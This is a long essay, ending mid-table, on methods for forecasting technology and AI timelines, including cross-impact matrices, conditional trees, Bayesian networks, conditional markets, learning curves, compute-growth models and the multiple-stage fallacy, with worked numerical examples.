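Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to collect judgements about how future events affect one another. In *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), Gordon explains that its first use was in a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away to mark its centenary. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward wrote a computer program that played almost the same game many times.

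An analyst first lists the events, usually 10 to 40, and asks experts for the initial probability of each. For every pair, the analyst then asks, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The answers form a matrix. Here is an invented matrix for three events that might happen by 2035: a serious AI accident, government restrictions on large training runs, and the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

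| | Accident | Restrictions | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| If an accident occurs | – | 50% | 50% |
| If restrictions occur | 20% | – | 20% |
| If the AI researcher arrives | 40% | 20% | – |

The experts judged each initial probability assuming that the other two events had not happened. In their view, an accident makes restrictions more likely, restrictions make the AI researcher less likely, and the AI researcher makes an accident more likely. The other three entries equal the initial probabilities, so they represent no effect.

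The computer picks an event at random, say restrictions, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.20, restrictions occur in this play, and the probability of the AI researcher falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The computer then picks one of the remaining events, decides it in the same way using its current probability, and continues until it has decided all three. It repeats this process thousands of times. An event's revised probability is the share of plays in which it occurs.

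With only three events, averaging over the six possible orders gives the exact result. The probability of an accident rises from 20 to 25 per cent, that of restrictions rises from 20 to 23.5 per cent, and that of the AI researcher falls from 50 to 47 per cent.

When several events affect the same one, the program needs a rule for combining their effects. Gordon converts probabilities to odds and multiplies the odds by a factor for each event. The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. If one event raises another's probability from 25 to 60 per cent, it raises the odds from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5. A second event of equal strength would raise the odds to 6.75, or a probability of 87 per cent. Adding 35 percentage points for each event would instead give 95 per cent after two events and more than 100 per cent after three.

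The random order has a large effect on the answer. The AI researcher has a 42.5 per cent chance if an accident is certain to happen at the start and a 47 per cent chance if an accident is ruled out, so the accident's effect is 4.5 points. But in half of the plays, the computer settles the AI researcher before restrictions, so restrictions come too late to matter. If restrictions always came first, the effect would be 9 points, which is the product of the two links (the accident raises the chance of restrictions by 30 points, and restrictions lower the chance of the AI researcher by 30 points). A forecaster who knows the order of events should use that order in the simulation.

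### The faults of cross-impact matrices

Experts often give probabilities that contradict each other. In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 50 per cent and event m has a probability of 60 per cent. Of 100 possible futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so they must happen together in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of n given m must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17 and 83 per cent. An expert who answers "zero" has to change that answer or one of the initial probabilities. Gordon regards this revision as one of the main benefits of the exercise, because the expert learns something about the two events.

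Answers can each fall within their limits and still conflict. In Gordon's illustrative matrix, event 1 has an initial probability of 25 per cent and event 2 of 40 per cent. Event 2 raises the probability of event 1 to 60 per cent, and event 1 raises the probability of event 2 to 50 per cent. If these are ordinary conditional probabilities, the probability that both events happen is 24 per cent by one calculation (0.40 × 0.60) and 12.5 per cent by the other (0.25 × 0.50). With the other three numbers unchanged, event 1 would have to raise the probability of event 2 to 96 per cent for the two results to agree.

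Such a matrix is defensible if its entries are causal effects, which need not match in this way. An accident can lead to restrictions without restrictions leading to accidents. Gordon's question about the "new probability" of an event is ambiguous, because one expert may answer with what event m would cause and another with what they would expect after learning that m had happened.

Experts can also count the same influence twice. If they already considered the chance of an accident when they gave restrictions a 20 per cent probability, the simulation adds the influence of accidents again. In that case, Gordon recommends treating the initial probabilities as final estimates and using the matrix only to check their coherence and test how they would change if something unexpected happened.

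The number of judgements grows quickly with the length of the list, because n events form n² − n ordered pairs and each pair needs a conditional judgement. Ten events need 90 judgements and 40 need 1,560. A shorter list saves work but may omit an event that matters, and an omitted event has no influence on the forecast.

Rare combinations of events are also a problem for the simulation. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, note that 11 factors with three possible outcomes each produce 177,147 scenarios. An average scenario would appear fewer than six times in a million runs. Experiments in *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) showed that the ranking of events by impact could also depend on whether the analyst used repeated simulation or a difference equation.

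Statisticians raised some of these problems early. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) gave the conditions that a set of probabilities must meet. They also gave limits on the chance of several events happening together, which could replace the simulation. Some later methods avoid probabilities and use only ratings of whether one factor affects another strongly or weakly. These methods are easier to use, but in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue that they are a poor basis for assessing risks, where an estimate may be too high but should not be too low. They are also a poor basis for adjusting a forecast date, because that requires a number.

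### Conditional trees

Cross-impact analysis takes the list of events as given, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which events are worth asking about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested their method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on many subjects. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction, then for events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by some nearer date and would raise that probability a lot. The person chose the best event, made it more specific and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the process for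 later dates. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events rather than likelier, less dramatic ones.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team used these quick forecasts, and rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose most of the questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts each answered a few.

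The team scored a question by how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty about the final question. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p) for a probability p. Entropy is highest at 50 per cent and zero when the person is certain. The score is the expected fall as a percentage of the starting entropy, so a question whose answer settled the final question would score 100 per cent.

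For example, suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of restrictions, which would lower her forecast to 20 per cent. If there are no restrictions, her forecast must rise to 57.5 per cent, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 50. The entropy of her forecast, using base-2 logarithms, is 1 before she learns whether there will be restrictions and 0.93 on average afterwards, so the question scores about 7 per cent. If she gave restrictions only a 2 per cent chance, the question would score about 0.6 per cent, even though restrictions would still lower her forecast to 20 per cent. Dramatic but improbable events, which people like to suggest, therefore get low scores.

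Even the best questions in the study scored in this modest range, leaving more than 85 per cent of the uncertainty in place. The superforecasters' highest average was 6.3 per cent, for a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would fail to respond effectively. The experts' highest average was 14.7 per cent, for a question about whether an AI system with both general ability and good signs of alignment would exist by 2070.

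Combinations of answers moved the forecasts much further. The superforecasters who assessed combinations started at an average of 0.94 per cent. Their average would rise to 6.2 per cent if AI caused mass deaths without an effective response and experts judged that extinction-level pathogens would soon be practical and fairly cheap. They gave that combination a 2.8 per cent chance of occurring. They would multiply their starting estimate by 10.7 if all four of the leading warning signs appeared, and by 0.3 if none did.

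These figures come from very few people. The highest-scoring question for 2030, about AI systems denying many people access to things like money or voting, averaged 3.6 per cent among the eight superforecasters. One of them gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened, which produced a score of 25 per cent. Without that person, the average would have been about 0.5 per cent. Two of the seven respondents also roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between the main survey and the survey of combinations.

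There is stronger evidence that the method finds better questions than usual. McCaslin and colleagues used the superforecasters' answers to compare their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The quick first filter was less successful. A question the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the list ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

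The main limitation for weighing causal chains is that the interviewers did not ask whether the events would cause extinction or only be signs of it. An event can be a very informative warning sign without affecting whether extinction happens. The scores therefore show which links deserve attention, but not how strong those links are.

### Bayesian networks

McCaslin and colleagues describe their trees as simplified Bayesian networks. In these networks, arrows run between events, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. The probability of a complete scenario is the product of the entries that match it, one from each table. Because the analyst never supplies the same information twice, the entries can't contradict each other as they can in a cross-impact matrix.

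A network also needs fewer numbers if each event has only a few direct influences. Specifying the probability of every combination of 10 yes-or-no events takes 1,023 numbers. A cross-impact matrix takes 100, including the initial probabilities, and a network in which no event has more than two arrows leading into it takes at most 35. A network can also include effects that pairwise judgements cannot express, such as an accident that leads to restrictions only if an election has just changed the government.

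A drawback is that the analyst has to decide which events influence which, and the arrows can't form a loop. In the invented matrix, the AI researcher affects accidents, accidents affect restrictions, and restrictions affect the AI researcher. To represent this in a network, the analyst would have to split the events by date, so that an accident in 2029 could affect restrictions in 2030, which could affect AI research in 2031. This adds events, but it also forces the analyst to consider delay.

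Roponen and Salo combine the two methods. Experts estimate how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to occur, and their program calculates probabilities for all the scenarios, even if some of the experts' answers are inconsistent. Its results can then be used to build a Bayesian network. Roponen and Salo tried the method in a study of what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces. The multiplier is the same in both directions, so if restrictions are twice as likely when accidents are known to occur, accidents must also be twice as likely when restrictions are known to occur. It therefore measures how strongly two events are associated but doesn't show which one causes the other.

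Two forecasters may disagree about the probabilities in a causal model or about its structure. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's structure and looking at the result. If two people reach similar answers with the same structure, their original disagreement was probably about which causes to include.

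### Conditional markets

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will happen if some condition is met, and get their money back if it is not. In one market, they might bet on whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by 2035 if governments restrict large training runs, and in a second, on whether one will arrive by then if governments do not. If the markets work well, the prices are estimates of the two conditional probabilities. The forecasting platform Metaculus offers something similar without the trading. In its *Conditional Trees* (2024), anyone can forecast extinction with and without each of the four most informative events from the institute's study.

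It is tempting to treat the difference between the two prices as the effect of the restrictions. It could even have the wrong sign. Suppose AI progress in the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to act if it is fast:

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of restrictions | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of AI researcher by 2035, no restrictions | 90% | 30% |
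| Chance of AI researcher by 2035, with restrictions | 70% | 10% |

Restrictions lower the chance of the AI researcher by 20 points in both columns. But well-informed traders would price the AI researcher at 61 per cent if restrictions happen, because progress was then probably fast (an 86 per cent chance), and at 48 per cent if they do not, because progress was then probably slow. Someone who treated this 13-point difference as the effect of restrictions would wrongly conclude that they speed up AI.

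The traders' prices correctly forecast what to expect given news of restrictions, but they don't measure the restrictions' effect on AI. Estimating that effect requires comparing cases in which progress was equally fast. A market could do this by including the pace of progress in the condition, provided that nothing else influenced both restrictions and AI. Choosing the policy at random would remove the problem altogether, but governments do not set AI policy that way.

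Conditional markets also give people little reason to think hard about unlikely conditions. If a condition has a 1 per cent chance of being met, traders can expect to get their stakes back with no profit 99 times out of 100. Long horizons weaken the incentive further, since few of today's forecasters will be alive to see their scores when the Metaculus series closes in July 2100.

### Finding the link that decides the result

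All of these methods leave wide ranges, so a forecaster needs to know which uncertainty matters most. The forecaster can find this out with a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing one link at a time, keeping the others at their best estimates, and recording how much the result changes.

Each link should vary over its own plausible range, because changing them all by the same percentage makes them look equally important. In a chain of multiplied elasticities, raising any one by 10 per cent raises the product by 10 per cent. The table applies plausible ranges to the 4.5-day estimate. The range for the improvement in researchers' effectiveness is invented, and so is the lower end of the elasticity's range, which comes from the example of scarce chips.

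| What varies | Range | Milestone arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in researchers' effectiveness | 2% to 30% | 0.9 to 12 days |
| Elasticity of research effort to researchers | 0.2 to 0.67 | 2.7 to 9 days |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5× to 10× a year | 2.2 to 6.4 days |
| Growth of training compute | 4× to 5× a year | 4.7 to 4.3 days |

The size of the initial improvement matters most, so more evidence about it would be the most useful. For a mechanism such as embryo selection or a change in immigration law, it is also the number forecasters have the least data on.

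The row for algorithmic efficiency shows why it is better to vary the underlying measurement than a number derived from it. Faster algorithmic progress implies a higher return to research, which increases the researchers' contribution. It also means effective compute is growing faster, so a given gain is worth fewer days. If the forecaster varied only the return, from 0.37 to 2.1, the result would appear to range from 1.6 to 9.3 days.

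Changing one link at a time can hide the effect of several estimates being wrong together. If every number in the table is at the end of its range that most favours the mechanism, the milestone arrives about 36 days earlier. That is eight times the original estimate, but far less than the delay of two years or more that halving the growth of compute would cause.

The same test works on a cross-impact matrix. In the three-event example, doubling the initial probability of an accident lowers the chance of the AI researcher by 0.3 of a percentage point, while doubling the initial probability of restrictions lowers it by 3 points. The forecaster should therefore spend more time on the politics of restrictions than on the frequency of accidents.

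When a link has no usable estimate, the forecaster can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. With an elasticity of 1/3 and a return of 1, a one-off improvement in researchers' effectiveness would have to be about 2,500-fold to bring the five-year milestone forward by a year. No elasticity measured today would hold over so large a change, but the figure rules out better schooling or easier visas as ways to gain that year. Cunningham and colleagues use the same method for the unmeasured link from AI capabilities to research effort. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increased research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

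## Is the mechanism already part of the trend?

Forecasters double count an effect when they add it to a trend that already includes it. This can spoil a forecast even if the effect is well measured.

Suppose the number of parcels a warehouse robot can sort in an hour has risen by 40 per cent a year for ten years. Of that growth, better training for engineers contributed a factor of 1.05 each year and everything else contributed a factor of 1.33. A forecaster extends the trend, then hears that engineering courses are still improving at the same rate and multiplies the annual growth factor by another 1.05. This raises the forecast to 47 per cent a year and puts a milestone that is ten years away about 15 months too early.

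| What happens to engineering courses | Correct growth per year | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| They keep improving at the old rate | 40% | 29-fold |
| They improve at twice the old rate | 47% | 47-fold |
| They stop improving | 33% | 18-fold |

In the last row, growth slows even though engineers remain as well trained as they are now. A steady trend already reflects the growth of its causes, so a cause has to keep growing for the trend to continue at the same rate.

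Elasticities make the correction exact for small changes. If a cause grows at rate g and the technology has an elasticity of e to it, the cause contributes e × g to the trend's growth rate. The forecaster should add only the difference between the future contribution and the past one:

adjustment = (e × g)_future − (e × g)_past

A new mechanism contributed nothing to the past trend, so forecasters add its full effect to the extrapolation. An old mechanism is already part of the trend and needs no adjustment unless its cause starts to grow at a different rate or the link between cause and effect changes strength.

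Some mechanisms began partway through the period the data covers. If the robots improved by 30 per cent a year for eight years and by 40 per cent a year for the last two, they improved by an average of 32 per cent a year over the decade. A forecaster who extends that average leaves out most of the recent change. Adding the full effect of the new mechanism to the average would give 42 per cent, which is two points too high.

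### Moore's law and Wright's law

To make this correction, a forecaster has to know how much each cause contributed, which is hard to tell when growth is steady. Economists have studied this problem most closely in the falling cost of manufactured goods.

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on an integrated circuit, which doubled about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a generalised version, in which each technology's cost falls exponentially with time at its own rate. Wright's law instead relates cost to experience, measured by cumulative production (the total number of units made so far). Every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 for the cost of building aeroplanes.

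If c is cost, t is time and Z is cumulative production, the two laws are:

Moore: c = c₀ × e^(−μt)

Wright: c = k × Z^(−ω)

If cumulative production Z grows at a steady rate g, time is proportional to the logarithm of Z. Substituting this for time in Moore's law gives Wright's law, with ω = μ/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) calls this relation Sahal's identity and confirms it with production data. Both laws can therefore be true of the same product, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out.

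Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, gives an example in which experience has no effect on cost. Outside research cuts the cost of solar panels by 20 per cent every two years, and each fall in price doubles demand. An industry that has already made 0.4 megawatts of panels sells 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 megawatts in the next three two-year periods. Cumulative production therefore doubles every two years, and cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. The data would fit a learning curve perfectly, even though lower costs are causing the extra production.

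Year-to-year changes in output do little to distinguish the two laws, because a running total smooths out those changes. Clancy reports that the two laws gave very similar forecasts for most of 51 products.

The two laws give different forecasts only when production departs from its usual growth rate. Suppose cumulative production in Clancy's industry starts doubling every four years instead of every two. After eight years, the cost would be 64 per cent of its starting level under Wright's law and 41 per cent under Moore's. A subsidy that suddenly increased cumulative production tenfold would cut the cost by 52 per cent under Wright's law and have no effect on it under Moore's.

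Most products probably combine the two. The economist William Nordhaus modelled a product whose cost falls at rate *a* with time and has an elasticity of −*b* to experience. Demand grows at rate *d* for outside reasons, and a 1 per cent cut in price raises it by *ε* per cent. If all of these are constant, a forecaster who compares cost with experience alone will find an elasticity of this size:

(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

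With a = 0.04, b = 0.15, d = 0.10 and ε = 1, the estimated learning coefficient is 0.39. The forecaster would conclude that each doubling of experience cuts cost by 24 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

### Production in the Second World War

Separating the effect of time from that of experience requires a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. A review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". Orders later levelled off and fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by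 the following spring.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has the monthly labour needed per unit for 152 production series, of which 124 were for aircraft and the rest for ships, vehicles and other Ford products. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third has ten price indices for War Department contracts.

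Lafond and colleagues then estimated how much of each change in cost was associated with growing experience and how much occurred at a steady monthly rate regardless of experience. The shares in the table follow from their results.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth of experience per month | Elasticity of cost to experience | Share of fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 6.6% | 20.1% | −0.217 | 67% |
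| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | −0.055 | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | −0.106 | 46% |

For labour, experience accounts for 4.4 points (20.1 × 0.217) of the monthly fall of 6.6, or 67 per cent. A forecaster who credited experience with the whole fall would have overstated the benefit of extra production by a factor of 1.5 for labour and 2.5 for unit costs. The published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

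The contract prices are the weakest evidence. Their elasticity was not statistically significant even in the main analysis, and it disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch of the War Department its own time trend in their *Online Appendix* (2021). The labour result barely changed under the same test. But labour per unit can fall because a factory buys more machines, which also cost money. And if old experience loses its value at the rate that best fits the data, the share due to experience drops from 67 to 54 per cent.

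Lafond and colleagues had no product-level data on research spending, so "experience" in their results includes any research that grew along with production, as well as practice on the production line. Cheaper weapons also do not show that war made industry more efficient overall. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944.

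I think the wartime study shows that experience cuts costs, but by less than the usual learning curve implies. The exact shares are specific to wartime factories making mostly fixed designs.

### Compute, algorithms and time horizons

AI forecasters have the same difficulty with compute. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew exponentially, so the trends alone can't show how far one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues combine the trends with a causal model in which compute has two effects. Developers can train a larger model, and they can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The main equation adds the two paths:

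g_Y = γ × (1 + ρ) × g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon and g_C is the growth rate of all compute used for research and training. The elasticity γ measures how much the horizon responds to training compute when algorithms stay the same, and ρ is the return to research. The equation assumes that developers split compute between training and experiments in a fixed ratio. It also leaves out the months that algorithms take to adjust.

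Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for ρ at OpenAI. With those values, 1 per cent more compute eventually makes the horizon about 0.9 per cent longer, with nearly half of the gain coming through algorithms. Compute therefore has both a direct effect and an indirect one. A forecaster who extends the trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency, then adds something because more compute will allow more experiments, counts the indirect effect twice. Lowering the forecast for compute growth without also lowering the one for algorithmic progress ignores that effect.

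To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues needed cases where compute varied but algorithms stayed the same. They used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained with much the same methods. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families.

Across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within groups, where each group was one model family on one benchmark. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of model size to training data changed from one size to the next. Correcting for this raised the variation explained to 95 per cent.

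This comparison resembles the wartime one, since it separates compute from the passage of time. But it tests only the direct path, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether more experiments produce better algorithms. That half of the effect still depends on the assumed equation. Most of the horizons were also estimated from other benchmarks, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two model families decisive.

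In the model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. This excludes, by assumption, a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware. The model is therefore not evidence against such an acceleration, and its forecasts hold only if none occurs.

### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projection runs to 2030, and they assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after that. Compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

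A system with a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The higher standard takes longer to reach, so more of the progress towards it happens after growth slows. For instance, if progress fell to a third of its old speed in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 would arrive four years late, and one due in 2032 would arrive eight years late.

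The delays are longer if the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven.

Spending in 2026 can't confirm or refute the projection, because the projected slowdown doesn't begin until 2028. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show no early slowdown, with training budgets growing 3.5-fold a year and capital spending on AI approaching $1 trillion a year. But these figures cover the whole industry, and a proper test would need OpenAI's own spending on research and training from 2028 onwards. Companies also revise their plans, so the projection is better read as a scenario.

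The horizon trend is a bigger problem for these dates. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, and progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours in late 2025, which is five doublings short of one working month (about 167 hours). At seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in late 2028. At four months, they would reach it in the summer of 2027, before the projected slowdown could delay it.

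Faster progress also casts doubt on the equation. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, horizons can grow faster only if compute does too, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. Either total research compute has grown faster than that, or a mechanism that was weak or absent before 2024 now contributes. In the second case, a forecaster extending the 2019–2025 trend should add an allowance for that mechanism.

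### When the trend needs a new mechanism

Leaving every new mechanism out of a forecast can also be a mistake. A smooth trend may have depended on a series of different causes, each taking over as the previous one ran out. In that case, extending the trend assumes that another cause will take over before the current one runs out.

In 2025 Epoch AI made an argument of this kind about the total compute that AI companies own. As a company buys more compute, it runs into limits that take longer to overcome. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at each scale of investment:

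| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

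Lead time grows by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in scale. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and wait to see what each step earns, because the returns are uncertain. Each step would then take longer than the last, which would matter less if investors paid for a thousandfold expansion all at once.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

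A forecaster who extends the old trend to 2030 is therefore assuming that something will keep lead times short. Epoch AI mentions several ways this could happen. Companies could obtain permits before they have the money, governments could pay for a crash programme, or robots could speed up construction. Investors might also learn to judge returns from benchmarks and commit to the next step sooner. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one fast project doesn't show that a whole industry can build chip factories that quickly.

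Events since then support the lead times more than the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI's later figure of about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre fits the table. Training compute is still growing about fivefold a year, but this isn't evidence against the predicted slowdown, because Epoch AI had said such growth could continue for another year or two if companies devoted more of their compute to training. However, investors as a group are already committing close to $1 trillion a year in capital spending, an amount Epoch AI expected to make them cautious.

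Chip supply gives a rough check on the date. The total computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending on chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. If OpenAI's compute grew in line with that spending, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2033. To get there by 2030, OpenAI would have to keep increasing its share of the world's chips.

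The size of the lead-time effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but in discussing uncertainty it compares four months with eight. An effect half as large would still delay the trillion-dollar date, though by much less than five years.

### Questions for telling a new mechanism from an old one

Before adding a mechanism to a trend, a forecaster can ask:

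- **When did it start?** Engineers' use of AI to write code hardly affects a trend fitted to 2015–2020, but it is already in one fitted to the past year.
- **Is the cause growing faster than it did during the years behind the trend?** Its size is not enough. A company that employs thousands of researchers needs to keep hiring at the old rate just to maintain their contribution.
- **Does it work through an input that the forecast already includes?** A surge in investment raises AI capability mainly by paying for compute. If the compute forecast already assumes that money, the surge adds nothing.
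- **Has the cause ever moved separately from the trend?** If both have always grown steadily, their correlation says little about the strength of the link. The forecaster needs something like wartime orders, or models of different sizes trained with the same methods.
- **Which past source of growth is about to run out, and what will replace it?** If a forecaster has already assumed that extra chips will make up for the expected limit on the length of training runs, those chips can't also be a reason for an earlier date.

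## Do forecasters rate long chains too low or too high?

When a mechanism is missing from the trend, forecasters have to judge how likely its chain of events is. Critics of multiplying the probabilities of each step say that this makes long chains look less likely than they are. Psychologists have found the opposite error, rating a chain too likely, in people who judge it as a single story. These claims can both be true because they concern different ways of estimating a probability.

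### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination could fail. Trump would have to stay ahead in a crowded field, withstand closer scrutiny, do well in the first two states to vote, hold on as other candidates dropped out, collect enough delegates and survive the endgame before the party convention. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6 per cent, which Silver rounded to 2.

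Trump won the nomination. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver still put Trump's chances well below 20 per cent late that year, and eventually wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". In his post-mortem he conceded that he had never built a real statistical model, and Wang (2016) agreed on this point in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Silver also suggested that he should have started from 10 to 12 per cent, which implies a chance of about 69 per cent at each of the six stages. A moderate error repeated at every stage had therefore made the total too low by a factor of five or six.

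A single surprise can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The stronger criticism is of how Silver reached the number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, used Silver's estimate as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's description of three errors that tend to occur together.

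One error is to multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose half of the candidates who look like Trump in August are durable and pass each of six stages with 90 per cent probability, and the other half are fragile and pass each with 10 per cent. In August, the chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably durable, so his chance at the second is 82 per cent, and at each later stage it is about 90 per cent. His overall chance in August is 27 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent from multiplying 50 per cent six times. Yudkowsky adds that people who know to use conditional probabilities still adjust too little, because imagining four victories changes their minds less than watching four victories would.

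Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky thought this error mattered little in Silver's case but had often seen it elsewhere.

The remaining error comes from people's preference for middling probabilities. If an outcome has a 90 per cent chance and someone splits it into ten necessary steps, the steps need an average probability of about 99 per cent. Few people would give a number that high for an uncertain future event. Someone who cautiously gave each step 90 per cent would get 35 per cent for the whole. A sceptic can therefore make an outcome seem less likely by listing more steps, even if readers supply all the probabilities themselves.

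### Many routes to one technology

Inventors can usually choose among several routes to a goal, while candidates must all pass through the same series of votes. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one method that works. People learned to fly with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets, without having to copy a bird's wing. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of obtaining uranium and plutonium at once because each looked doubtful. When vacuum tubes could hardly shrink any further, engineers kept making computers smaller by switching to transistors.

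Considering only one way to complete each step can make a long chain look much less likely than it is. Suppose a technology needs four components, and engineers can try three independent methods for each, every one with a 40 per cent chance of working. A critic who considers only one method per component would put the chance of getting all four at 0.4^4, or 2.6 per cent. But the chance that at least one of the three methods works is 78 per cent, so the chance of getting all four components is 38 per cent.

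That calculation assumes the methods fail for unrelated reasons. Gwern's examples also come mostly from technologies that succeeded, which makes it easy to find a method that worked. Companies developing the Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in vacuum tubes, abandoned the original air bearings, the overland vacuum tubes and the plan to reuse existing land corridors. They were free to try other designs, yet development has largely ceased, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023).

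### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates of the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use "transformative AGI" to mean AI that meets this definition and is in widespread use. They divided its arrival into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

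| Step by 2043 | Probability | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody yet knows how to do it |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice and feedback |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains |
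| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Basic physical tasks are still unsolved |
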